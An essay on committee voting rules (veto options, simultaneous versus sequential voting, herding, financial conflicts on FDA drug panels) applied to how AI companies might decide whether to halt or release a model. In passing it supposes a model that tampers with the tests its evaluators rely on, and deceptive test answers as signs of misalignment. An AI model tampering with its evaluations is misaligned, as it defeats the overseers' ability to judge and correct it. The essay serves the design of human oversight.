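Under unanimity, a single vote against a proposal blocks it, so a member with mildly bad news must either block the proposal or vote for it despite her doubts. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) analyses a rule that lets members consent, dissent or veto. The proposal passes if enough members consent and nobody vetoes, so a member can register a doubt without blocking the proposal on her own.

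The simplest example has three members, each with evidence that is right two-thirds of the time. Suppose they are voting on whether to release a model that is equally likely to be safe or misaligned, and that releasing a misaligned model is as bad as withholding a safe one.

Under unanimity, a member with an alarming finding can change the outcome only if the other two consent to release the model. In equilibrium, she consents despite her finding 32% of the time. The committee then releases 16.4% of misaligned models and stops 53.7% of safe ones, so it decides correctly 65.0% of the time.

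Under the veto rule, with two consents needed, members with reassuring findings consent and members with alarming findings dissent. Nobody vetoes. A veto would change the result only if the other two had consented, and in that case the evidence favours release by two findings to one. The committee follows the majority of its evidence and is right 74.1% of the time. (Bouton and colleagues give a figure of about 88% for unanimity in this example, which matches the ratio of 65.0% to 74.1%.)

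The veto rule's gain over unanimity comes entirely from fewer false halts, which fall from 53.7% to 25.9%. Missed halts rise from 16.4% to 25.9%. Someone worried about misaligned models might reasonably object to that trade, which arises only because the example treats the two errors as equally bad. If a missed halt were more than twice as bad as a false one, a single alarming finding would justify stopping the model, so members would use their vetoes and the two rules would give identical results. In the committee of five members who are each right 80% of the time, the veto rule reduces both errors even when they are equally bad. Missed halts fall from 11.1% to 5.8% and false halts from 37.2% to 5.8%.

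The number of consents required can also vary with the stakes. Bouton and colleagues prove that, when members share the same goals and weigh errors the same way, there is always a number that lets the committee act correctly on its combined evidence. For instance, if a five-member committee should halt whenever two members have alarming findings, release should require four consents.

The veto is for the rare case in which one member's evidence outweighs everyone else's. If the errors are equally bad and her four colleagues have reassuring findings, a member's finding would have to be more than 256 times as likely if the model is misaligned as if it is safe to outweigh theirs. An engineer might be in that position if she had found proof that the model had tampered with the tests her colleagues relied on, but they could outvote her under plain majority rule.

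In *Unanimous rules in the laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2017) tested both rules on volunteers who had a common reward, voted simultaneously and could not talk. When the two kinds of clue were equally informative, groups using the veto rule made about a third as many mistakes as groups using unanimity, nearly all because they accepted good proposals that unanimity groups turned down. When one bad clue was enough to settle the question, the two rules did not differ significantly. Both results match the theory.

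If the proposal is to release a model, rejecting a good proposal is a false halt, so the experiment suggests that the veto rule mainly prevents needless halts of harmless models. If the proposal is to halt a model, rejecting a good proposal is a missed halt, so the same rule makes the committee safer, but it also lets one member block the halt of a dangerous model. In the theory, a member with a private reason to prefer the status quo vetoes whatever the evidence. A company that gives members vetoes over halts therefore has to be sure that none of them has such a reason. If the vetoes are over releases, the company risks only needless delay from such a member.

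The rule also depends on members using the middle option, which is to dissent without vetoing. If nobody else does, a lone dissent has the same effect as consent, and the committee can revert to behaving as it would under unanimity. The wording of the ballot may matter too. Bouton and colleagues tested a version with the same three choices under different labels, in which a vote against the proposal was a veto and the milder choice was a form of abstention. An unsophisticated voter whose clue counted only mildly against the proposal would naturally vote against it, and so block it by accident.

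The UN Security Council has used a similar rule for decades. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The UN Charter appears to require all five to vote in favour, but the Council soon came to accept that an abstention does not block a resolution. Between 1946 and 1997 it adopted 300 of its 1,068 resolutions without the support of all five, including one in 1973 on which all five abstained. Observers credit this practice with letting the Council act at all in its early years, although there is no way to test this by rerunning those votes under the stricter rule.

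The Council also shows why a good voting rule cannot replace discussion: members cannot act on evidence they don't have, whatever the threshold or veto. Early in 1994, before the genocide in Rwanda, several of the main actors knew that militias were training in large numbers, that there were hidden stores of weapons, and that someone was registering Tutsis in the capital. They did not share this intelligence with the Council when it made its key decisions.

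### What the laboratory leaves out

Everyone in these experiments knows how reliable the clues are, so they can easily infer something from other people's votes. A company's safety committee, by contrast, may disagree about whether a deceptive answer in a test is a sign of misalignment or a quirk of the test. Suppose a member with reassuring evidence thinks her colleagues' judgments are right only 60% of the time. Four votes to halt then give odds of about 1.3 to 1, instead of 64 to 1, and she has little reason to defer to them. Such disputes may reduce strategic voting, but they also make a straw poll less informative. A count of "alarmed" and "not alarmed" doesn't show what the members disagree about, so they would need to argue over the test itself.

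Laboratory volunteers are also paid only for the group's decision, whereas a committee member who votes to halt a model that her chief executive wants to release may damage her career even if she is outvoted. Under majority rule, her vote changes the decision only when her four colleagues split evenly, which happens in 15.4% of cases if each is right 80% of the time. If she weighed the harm to her career against the benefit to the company, a correct halt would have to be worth about 6.5 times the penalty before she would risk it. Neither Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model nor any of these experiments includes a penalty for an individual's vote. An anonymous straw poll could remove some of the penalty, though in a committee of five the others can often guess who objected.

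Goeree and Yariv's groups with conflicting interests most closely resemble a company under commercial pressure, and it is encouraging that discussion helped even there. But the experimenters created those interests with small payments, and the participants did not have to work together afterwards. An overdue release pushes every committee member in the same direction, so their biases do not cancel out. Members may also have spent months building the model and come to believe in it, and that bias is harder to correct for than an assigned payoff.

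## The FDA's change from sequential to simultaneous voting in 2007

The outside experts who advise the FDA on whether to approve new drugs and medical devices, unlike laboratory volunteers, vote on real products, in public and under their own names. They voted aloud, one after another, until the summer of 2007, and have voted simultaneously since. The FDA publishes meeting transcripts, so researchers can compare the two periods. The change is the closest thing to a field test of sequential voting in a committee of experts.

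### How a panel works

The FDA decides many applications without an advisory committee but convenes one for difficult cases, such as a drug whose trials gave conflicting results. Each standing committee covers one field, such as arthritis or lung disease, and normally has 11 members who serve for four years, as Urfalino and Costa (2010) explain in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*. Most members are doctors or scientists. The members also include a consumer representative, who votes, and a drug industry representative, who doesn't. The FDA often adds temporary members who know a particular disease or product, so between 6 and 18 people usually vote.

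Before a meeting, the FDA and the company each send panel members a file of evidence. At the meeting, both present their analyses and answer questions, and members of the public may speak. The panel then discusses questions the FDA has drafted, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and members vote yes or no, or abstain. A "no" on approval corresponds to a vote to halt an AI model, and failing to reject a harmful drug corresponds to a missed halt.

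The votes are advisory. The FDA followed 81.8% of majority recommendations and 97.4% of unanimous ones, according to Chan and Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the largest study of the 2007 change. The difference does not prove that unanimity persuades the agency, because panels are more likely to be unanimous when the evidence is clear, and the FDA might well have reached the same conclusion alone in those cases.

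Studies differ on whether the FDA or its advisory panels are more cautious when they disagree. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covers 2008 to 2015, when the FDA tended to be less willing than its panels to approve products. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, when the FDA was more willing. Over those years the agency also asked fewer panels to vote. Its commissioner, Robert Califf, said in 2023 that the purpose of a panel "is not to produce gladiator votes". His remark worried Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants to keep the votes.

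### From spoken votes to buttons

Under the old procedure, the chair picked someone to start and the microphone went round the table in seating order. Each member stated their name and vote, and often their reasons, before the next member spoke. Going first could be uncomfortable. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a member whom the chair asked to open the vote on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

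Panel members began voting simultaneously around 1 August 2007, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. They state their votes for the record and explain them only after the count. Panels made this change before the FDA published any rule. *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* (FDA Law Blog, 2007) reports that the draft guidance came out that November. The final version followed in August 2008.

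The final version, the FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), gives several reasons for simultaneous voting. Early votes could create momentum that sways later voters, perhaps without their noticing, and a passionate audience could make this worse. A remark during the vote could influence those still waiting, or change the meaning of the question so that members were answering different questions. The agency also had its reputation to protect. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of having missed its dangers. In February 2005 a panel voted 17 to 15 to let the drug return. Critics suspected that conformity on the panels favoured drug companies. Announcing the final guidance to the press, the FDA said it wanted to avoid "any perception" that members influenced one another's votes.

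The agency kept the votes public because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion. Urfalino and Costa add an argument from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A secret ballot protects a voter who fears punishment from someone powerful, because that person cannot tell how she voted. It does not change the incentive of a voter who profits from the result, and it hides her vote from critics. An AI company's committee could easily include an engineer who fears the chief executive and a colleague who owns shares in the firm. A secret ballot would let the engineer vote without fear of punishment, but it would also protect the shareholder from criticism. It would often fail to protect anyone, because a unanimous count reveals every vote, and 17 of the 38 panel votes that Urfalino and Costa examined from before the change were unanimous.

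### What herding does to a count

The five-member committee from earlier sections shows what the FDA was worried about. The assumptions are the same as for the jury rules, except that members now vote in turn. Each member votes for whichever conclusion seems more likely given her own evidence and the votes so far. If both seem equally likely, she follows her own evidence.

Suppose the first two members vote to halt. The third has reassuring evidence, but the two earlier votes put the odds of misalignment at 16 to 1, and her evidence lowers them only to 4 to 1, so she also votes to halt. The fourth and fifth members learn nothing new from her vote, so they vote to halt too, whatever their own evidence. The last three members are herding, and the decision rests on the evidence of the first two.

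| | Simultaneous vote | Sequential vote with herding |
|---|---|---|
| Five members: decision is right | 94.2% | 92.7% |
| Five members: vote is unanimous | 32.8% | 68.0% |
| Five members: unanimous vote is wrong | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Eleven members: decision is right | 98.8% | 94.1% |

Herding reduces a small committee's accuracy only slightly, but it makes the committee's unanimous votes much less informative. Anyone who treats a 5–0 vote as the agreement of five independent experts will be far too confident. This is a particular danger when the vote is advisory, because a chief executive or an agency then decides how much weight to give the count. Herding also wastes most of the benefit of a larger committee, since eleven members who herd are no more accurate than five who vote simultaneously.

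Real experts do not herd this much. Newham and Midjord analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions that drug panels answered between 1996 and 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions under sequential voting and 29% under simultaneous voting. The drop could have causes other than the voting rule, so they built a statistical model of how members vote. In the model, each member forms a private assessment of the drug. Some vote on that alone, while others also weigh the votes they have heard. Newham and Midjord estimated the number of each type partly from the exact order of yes and no votes before 2007, and used the later votes to estimate how members behave when they have nobody to follow.

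Of the members, 48% were willing to follow earlier votes. Simulations with the fitted model suggest that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without hearing her colleagues. A gap is expected, because earlier votes often match a member's own view or are too mixed to outweigh it. In *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, the version of this work published by Newham and Midjord (2018), the estimate was similar, at about 8% of all members (46% considered earlier votes, and 17% of those herded).

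One member of a 2003 panel admitted to something close to herding. He thought everyone should answer no, with caveats, to a safety question about a lung drug, but he voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", provided the company did follow-up work. Urfalino and Costa found the remark in the transcript.

An estimated 55% of temporary members were willing to follow earlier votes, compared with 38% of regular members. Patient representatives were the least willing, at 32%, although that estimate is imprecise. An AI company that invites an outside specialist to a single meeting should therefore be especially careful not to let her hear the insiders' votes before she casts her own. Members' standards of proof also differed. Consumer representatives voted yes only if they thought a yes vote was at least 67% likely to be correct, while patient representatives needed 49%.

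Newham and Midjord also use the model to estimate that a member's private assessment was wrong about 20% of the time, which happens to match the figure assumed for the five-member committee. They inferred this from how often panel members agreed with one another, without checking the votes against what later happened to the drugs. If members relied on the same mistaken source, the estimate would overstate their accuracy.

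Given these estimates, simultaneous voting makes better use of the members' information, especially when each member's evidence is weak. Newham and Midjord explain on their poster that herds form in both directions and that the loss under sequential voting comes from the rare herds that are mistaken.

### When the order should not matter

This kind of herding depends on members voting for the answer they think is more likely to be right. A member who considers only the cases where her vote would change the outcome, as the strategic jurors did, reaches a different conclusion.

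The third voter has reassuring evidence, but the two members before her have voted to halt. Three votes are enough for a halt, so her vote matters only if both remaining members vote to continue. If the other four members all follow their evidence, that would mean two alarming findings and two reassuring ones, plus her own reassuring one. The odds would then be 4 to 1 that the model is safe, so she should vote to continue, as she would have done in a simultaneous vote.

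Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione proved a general version of this result in 2000. When members are alike and choose between two options, an equilibrium of the simultaneous vote in which everyone uses the same informative strategy is also an equilibrium when they vote one at a time, in any order. Seeing earlier votes adds nothing, because a member whose vote is decisive already knows how the others must have split. The theorem shows that voting in turn need not make sensible people herd, although they still might, because a sequential vote can have other equilibria.

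FDA panels depart from the theorem. Their votes are advisory, and the FDA considers the discussion and the whole count, so a vote can matter without tipping the majority. Members also vote under their own names and may dislike standing alone. Some stop worrying once the result is settled. In 2001, with the count at five to two, the last voter on an arthritis drug remarked that "my vote won't swing the balance".

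The most important difference between real panels and the theorem is that panel members talk before they vote. The theorem takes each member's evidence as given before voting starts. If the voting procedure changes how hard members work to learn from one another, it can change the decision even if nobody herds. Suppose better discussion raised each member's accuracy from 80% to 85% and left their errors independent. A simultaneous vote of five would then be wrong 2.7% of the time instead of 5.8%. Eliminating herding altogether would reduce the error rate by less, from 7.3% to 5.8%.

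### Broader discussion

Chan and Markou think something like this happened. They collected transcripts and minutes from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, in which panels voted on 1,091 questions about particular drugs and devices. The switch affected every panel at once and the panels did not choose it, so Chan and Markou compared meetings before and after it.

The share of unanimous votes fell from nearly 45% to about 26% after the change. Differences in the products, the length of the meetings, the wording of the questions or the members' backgrounds could explain some of that fall. After adjusting for these, Chan and Markou estimate that the share fell from 44.5% to 32.1%.

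To measure how widely a panel's discussion ranged, the researchers used software that places each word in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. The words are more spread out when a meeting covers more subjects. After the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, the variance along each dimension grew by an average of 3.3%. It fell slightly in the five dimensions that varied most and rose in 93 of the other 95. These figures don't show which extra subjects the panels discussed, but the change was broad rather than confined to a few topics.

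Panels with broader discussions were less often unanimous. When Chan and Markou accounted for breadth of discussion, it explained 52.5% of the effect of the switch on unanimity, and the remainder was no longer statistically significant. They reasonably conclude that herding is at best an incomplete explanation, but their result does not show that herding was absent, because the margin of error on the remainder includes both no effect and an effect larger than the whole estimated fall in unanimity. Broader discussion also may not have caused the disagreement, since a difficult drug gives a panel more to talk about and more to disagree about, and statistical controls for the type of application can only partly account for a drug's difficulty.

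Their explanation is that questioning colleagues takes effort. Asking a colleague to explain her view takes time and can expose one's own ignorance. A member who expects to hear everyone's vote and reasons in turn can wait to learn them without asking. If everyone votes at the same moment by pressing a button, she has to ask beforehand.

Members' behaviour fits this account. The share of questions addressed to voting members by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Speaking time became more even, as did the confidence and status that members projected in their language. Their tone became more positive and their speech more spontaneous, at least as measured by a commercial language-analysis program.

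The FDA's final guidance also encouraged chairs to generate a "robust discussion" before any vote and to ask for the views of all members, including those without a vote. A chair who followed that advice would address members by name, encourage quiet members to speak and broaden the discussion, even if members still voted in turn. Chan and Markou checked their results by comparing meetings under the same chair, but that chair would have received the new advice along with the new voting procedure, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A company designing a halt committee can easily adopt both practices, so it hardly needs to know how much each one contributed.

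Discussion was also broader when members came from more professions, had attended more meetings together and, to some extent, had financial ties to industry. The finding about shared meetings fits Newham and Midjord's estimate that regular members herd less than temporary ones. Both results support using a standing committee rather than assembling one for each decision, provided that its members have different kinds of expertise.

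### Fewer bad approvals

More disagreement is useful only if it leads to better decisions, so Chan and Markou followed the new drugs that panels had recommended and the FDA had then approved. They counted an error when a drug was withdrawn from the market for safety or lack of efficacy, or when the FDA later added or strengthened a boxed warning, its most serious safety label.

| | Before the change | After the change |
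|---|---|---|
| Panel recommended approval | 78 of 116 (67.2%) | 155 of 215 (72.1%) |
| FDA approved a recommended drug | 70 of 78 (89.7%) | 145 of 155 (93.5%) |
| Drug later withdrawn | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| New boxed warning after approval | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The share of drugs that panels recommended rose slightly after the change, though not by a statistically significant amount. If panels had simply become stricter, that share would have fallen. Fewer bad approvals without more refusals is what one would expect if the panels' judgment had improved.

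The evidence that errors fell is uneven, however. In an interview for Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan called decisions under simultaneous voting "more than twice as effective", citing the withdrawal rates. Those rates are based on 11 drugs. If the risk of withdrawal had never changed, six or more of the 11 would fall in the earlier group by chance about one time in ten.

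Problems with drugs approved earlier have also had longer to appear. Chan and Markou allowed for this with a survival analysis, which compares how quickly problems appear. Only the result for new boxed warnings was statistically significant. Drugs from the later period received them at about 6% of the earlier rate, with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 45%. The estimated rate of withdrawals was also lower, at about a quarter of the earlier rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimated rate of strengthened warnings was almost five times the earlier rate, but this estimate was no more reliable.

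Even the result for new warnings has another possible explanation. Before the change, 27 of the 70 approved drugs (39%) carried a boxed warning from the start, compared with 77 of 145 (53%) afterwards. Chan and Markou see a warning at approval as a sign that the panel spotted the risk in time, and better discussion may have helped. But Vioxx may also have made FDA staff more willing to attach warnings, whatever the panel said. In that case, the agency would have become more cautious in labeling drugs while approving them at the same rate.

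No group of panels kept the old procedure, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the switch. The FDA also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest in the same years. Chan and Markou adjusted for members' financial ties, and their main results held when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change, and again when they looked only at panels where at least three-quarters of the members had served both before and after it. These checks make a gradual change in membership a less likely explanation, but they cannot rule out the effect of something else that happened in 2007.

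The study also cannot count false halts, because a drug that the FDA rejects seldom reaches patients. Simultaneous voting might have made false halts rarer, more common or neither. The steady approval rate is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence if the mix of good and bad drugs changed.

### Where the accounts conflict

In Newham and Midjord's simulations, herding alone accounts for much of the fall in unanimity. When a drug was as likely to deserve approval as not, the simulated panels were unanimous 25% of the time under sequential voting and 9% under simultaneous voting. That fall of 16 percentage points is close to the 19-point fall in their data. Chan and Markou find a smaller fall after adjustment and attribute about half of it to discussion, so much less of it could be due to herding.

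The studies disagree because of what each model leaves out. In Newham and Midjord's model, members do not talk to each other. The model uses votes from after 2007 to estimate how well informed members were before the switch, which is reasonable only if the switch did not change what they learned in discussion. If Chan and Markou are right, the switch did change that. Members who had heard the same narrow discussion would also tend to vote alike, and the model could count some of that agreement as herding. Chan and Markou do not use the order of individual votes, which is the most direct evidence of one member following another. Herding and narrow discussion probably both contributed, but neither study can determine how much each did.

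Urfalino and Costa think that both explanations miss part of what changed. They read the transcripts of 38 votes by six drug panels from January 2005 to July 2007, and compared the results with 83 votes by the same panels up to the end of 2009. Before the switch, a member could attach conditions to a spoken vote. In 2006 a panel considered whether the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis. The official count was seven yes, eight no and one abstention, but four of the seven had said yes only for short-term use. Another member asked whether he could vote yes for the short term and no for the long term. The chair told him to choose, and he voted no. Five people with similar opinions were therefore counted on opposite sides. If the chair had held them all to the question as worded, the count might have been three yes and twelve no.

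Conditional votes may have decided the 2005 vote on Vioxx. Four of the 17 members who voted for the drug's return attached restrictions, such as a lower dose. Without them, the vote would have been 13 in favour and 15 against. This was the only one of the 38 votes in which conditions could have changed the outcome, but it was also among the most consequential. A committee deciding on an AI model could easily make the same mistake if a member votes for release "with restrictions" and the chair records a plain yes. The FDA addressed the problem by settling what the question meant before the vote and hearing explanations afterwards.

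Abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4.1% of votes when silent voting removed the option of a conditional yes. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, argue that observers have underestimated the effect of abolishing the spoken vote. The transcripts they studied show few cases of one vote changing another. Members switched 15 votes in five meetings, most of them in a repeat ballot that followed a complaint about abstentions and the rest after comments or renewed discussion. This is weak evidence against herding because the transcripts don't show whether a member changed her mind before her turn to vote.

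In the same sample, unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36%, but the share of votes in which at least three-quarters of the panel agreed rose slightly, from 68% to 71%. Newham and Midjord found that the average majority shrank only from 87% to 84%. The switch seems mostly to have turned unanimous votes into large majorities. That would rarely change a decision made by majority rule, but it could matter a great deal where one or two objections are enough to halt a model, or where a chief executive wants to know whether anyone dissented.

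An older finding does not fit neatly with any of these accounts. Broniatowski and Magee's *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers meetings of a heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005 in which at least one member dissented. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority. Under simple herding, they should be in the minority less often, because later voters would conform. In the five-member example, a dissenting vote can come only before a herd forms, and the fifth voter is never in the minority.

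The pattern also appeared in meetings where this panel voted simultaneously, although the evidence there was weaker. Speaking order might explain this, since members were not voting in sequence. Members who speak early can define the issues and win over their colleagues, so that the majority forms around them, while those who speak late may find that the others have already made up their minds. Because the study left out unanimous votes, it could also have missed the meetings in which late voters conformed most. It covers a single panel, and Newham and Midjord found no clear effect of seating in their much larger set of drug votes. Still, a chair can guard against the problem with little effort by changing who speaks first, or by asking members to write down their concerns before anyone speaks.

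On device panels from 2011 to 2016, all of which met after the switch, members who spoke more were more likely to vote against the majority, according to *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*. Members who talk a lot therefore do not necessarily lead the majority. Dissenters may have spoken more because they had more to explain.

Research that does not rely on the 2007 change also supports the importance of discussion. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) models how panels between 2007 and 2020 learned from questioning the company and the FDA, and then simulates shorter meetings. Cutting the time for discussion generally made recommendations much less accurate. Replacing the members with government scientists or researchers from leading institutions helped in some cases but not others. The model assumes that everyone learns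 from the same public answers, so it cannot test whether members learn from one another's private knowledge, as Chan and Markou believe they do.

Canen and Iaryczower also estimated an informal rule for ending discussion, which appears in no FDA guidance. Panels decided by simple majority, but most behaved as if every member had to agree before the discussion could end. One doubter could therefore prolong the discussion but not block the result. An AI company could write a similar distinction into its own rules by requiring a majority to decide on a halt and a much higher threshold to end discussion.

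## Financial ties and votes on FDA drug panels

In February 2005, an FDA panel voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return to the market. It would have voted the other way without the members who had worked for drug companies. The panel's 32 voting members spent three days considering Vioxx and two related painkillers, Celebrex and Bextra, which Pfizer was still selling. Studies had linked all three drugs to heart disease. A week later, The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 had recently worked for Merck, for Pfizer, or for Novartis, which was seeking approval for a similar drug.

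| Question | Full panel | Ten members with ties | Other 22 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should Bextra stay on sale? | 17–13, two abstaining | 9–1 | 8–12, two abstaining |
| Should Vioxx return? | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |
| Should Celebrex stay on sale? | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |

CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* and California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* give the same vote counts for Bextra and Vioxx, and subtracting the votes of members with financial ties reverses both results. Across all three drugs, members with ties voted in favour 93% of the time and the others 56%. Almost everyone supported Celebrex, which narrows the overall gap. On the two disputed drugs alone, the figures were 90% and 36%.

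If ties had nothing to do with votes, the chance that at least nine of the ten would be on the winning side of the Vioxx vote is about 0.6%. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because people looked into this panel only after its votes had surprised them. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that often criticises the FDA, compiled the list of ties from medical journals and other public records. The recount also assumes that the other 22 members would have voted the same way without the ten. Some might not have, because the panel voted aloud and in turn.

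The FDA did not treat the ties as an obstacle. At each session an official read a statement saying that any potential conflicts were mitigated because the panel was discussing general issues and not approving a product. The agency later said it had screened the members under its usual ethics rules, the NZ Herald reported. Eight of the ten said their ties had not influenced their votes, and the other two declined to comment. Yet the FDA had at first withdrawn its invitation to Curt Furberg, a drug safety expert without such ties, after he commented publicly on Bextra's risks, according to the Pink Sheet's *Bextra Meta-Analyses Could Be Taken Up At February COX-2 Advisory Cmte*. The agency seems to have considered a public opinion about the drug a bigger problem than past work for its maker.

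Pfizer withdrew Bextra later in 2005 at the FDA's request, and by April 2007 Celebrex was the only drug of its kind still on sale in the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA panel turns down Merck pill* (2007). These outcomes matched the recommendations of the 22 members without ties. This is some evidence that those members judged better, though the FDA was also under heavy public pressure to be strict.

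### How often members with ties change the result

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 drug panel meetings from 2001 to 2004 for Public Citizen. Committee members disclosed a conflict in 28% of their appearances but were recused in only 1%. Removing everyone with a conflict from the counts did not change the result of any vote.

That finding rests on 23 votes, although the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* applied it to all 221. Only 110 of the meetings concerned a specific product, and only 76 of those had a suitable yes-or-no vote. In 34 of the 76 the panel was unanimous, so removing members could not have reversed the result, and in many others nobody had a conflict. That leaves 23 divided votes in which someone had a conflict. Finding no reversals in 23 votes is compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about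 12%. The 2005 painkiller panel met after the study period, and the researchers would have excluded it anyway because the FDA had classed it as a general discussion.

Lurie and colleagues also compared individuals at the same meeting. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug than members without such ties, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 28%. Members with ties to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, were 26% less likely to vote for it, but that estimate came from 11 meetings and could easily be due to chance.

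Both results are the reverse of what would be expected from self-interest, since a competitor's consultant has a reason to want the drug to fail. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry. They also point out that the FDA may have screened out people with the most serious ties to sponsors. The FDA instead concluded that the ties were not corrupting the votes, because members tended to vote against their financial interests.

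The agency then paid the research firm Eastern Research Group to expand the study. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added panels on vaccines and medical devices and extended the data to March 2008. It covered 172 usable votes, and at least one member had a conflict in 139 of them. Removing the members with conflicts changed seven outcomes. Four majorities became even splits, and two even splits became majorities, one for the product and one against. The only complete reversal was of a 2007 vote, 9 to 6 in favour of giving FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, to children aged one to four with no history of wheezing.

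The seven changes amount to 5% of the 139 votes, but 65 of those votes were unanimous. Among the 74 divided votes, the rate was 9%, and most of the changes involved an even split.

Removing members with conflicts made the margin less favourable to the product in 91 of the 139 votes and more favourable in 36. Much of this difference is arithmetic rather than evidence of bias, because removing anyone from a panel that unanimously supports a drug shrinks the majority. Among divided votes, the margin became less favourable in 38 and more favourable in 27. When Ackerley and colleagues removed only the members with ties to the sponsor, the numbers were 19 and 18, which is no sign of bias.

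Their comparisons of individual members were similarly inconclusive. As in the earlier study, members with ties to competitors voted for products more often than expected, 95 times against a predicted 82.5. Members with ties to sponsors did so slightly less often than expected, though the difference was not statistically significant. But the method counted anyone who had worked for both the sponsor and a competitor in both groups, and it gave a university research grant the same weight as a personal shareholding. If only certain ties affect votes, mixing them with the rest could hide the effect.

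### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 drug panel members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour than members without ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49 (p = 0.03). The odds ratio was 4.97 (p = 0.005) for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, it was 1.16, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48).

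An odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting yes, or odds of 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to 1.49 to 1, which is a 60% chance (1.49 / 2.49). So a ratio of 1.49 does not make a yes vote 49% more likely, and the change in probability depends on how likely a yes vote was to begin with.

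| Chance of a yes vote without ties | With ties to sponsor and competitors | With ties to sponsor only | With a seat on the sponsor's advisory board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 27% | 55% |
| 50% | 54% | 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 82% | 86% | 95% |

AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports the author's summary that a tie to the sponsor may add about ten percentage points to the chance of a yes vote. The middle row agrees with this figure. For a member of the sponsor's advisory board, the shift is large enough to turn a probable no into a probable yes.

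Members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone also tended to vote more favourably, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016). Members who had taken honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less favourable than members with no ties. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that the associations were strongest for the ties with the greatest potential for gain.

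The contrast between exclusive and mixed ties is less secure than these results suggest. The fact that only one estimate is statistically significant doesn't show that the two differ. The p-values imply margins of error of roughly 1.04 to 2.14 for exclusive ties and 0.77 to 1.75 for mixed ones, which overlap heavily. If the estimates are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The advisory board result is stronger because its range starts at about 1.6, but the range extends to about 15, so the size of the association is very uncertain.

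If the contrast is real, it may arise because someone with several clients depends less on any one of them and so risks less by displeasing it. Or the people whom several companies hire may be different to begin with, perhaps more expert or more sceptical. A second client would make a biased adviser more independent only if the first explanation is right. Pham-Kanter worries that an adviser with one tie might seek out others to look unbiased, so a rule that exempted everyone with mixed ties would encourage evasion.

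### What excluding experts costs

Drug companies and government agencies both want advice from the people who know most about a disease. Lurie and colleagues describe a panel that considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest.

Congress tightened the rules on financial conflicts in 2007. From that October, members needed a waiver to take part in a meeting that could affect their finances. The FDA could grant one only if the panel needed that member's expertise, and the law capped the number of waivers each year. In 2011 the head of the FDA's drug centre said the restrictions had made it hard to fill vacancies with experienced people.

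Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, argue that conflict-of-interest rules do more harm than good. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found that members with conflicts were consistently, but only slightly, more likely to vote for approval. Under a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to do so. Characteristics such as a member's level of expertise predicted votes better than financial ties did. They also report that after the 2007 law, the average expertise of panel members fell sharply and members voted for approval more often, though the law's supporters presumably wanted the opposite.

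The fall in expertise is the most important part of this case. The rise in approval votes is harder to interpret. The FDA switched its panels to simultaneous voting only two months before the law took effect, so a comparison of the years before and after reflects both changes. A yes vote is also not necessarily a mistake, and Chan and Markou's data give some reason to think that bad approvals became rarer in the same period.

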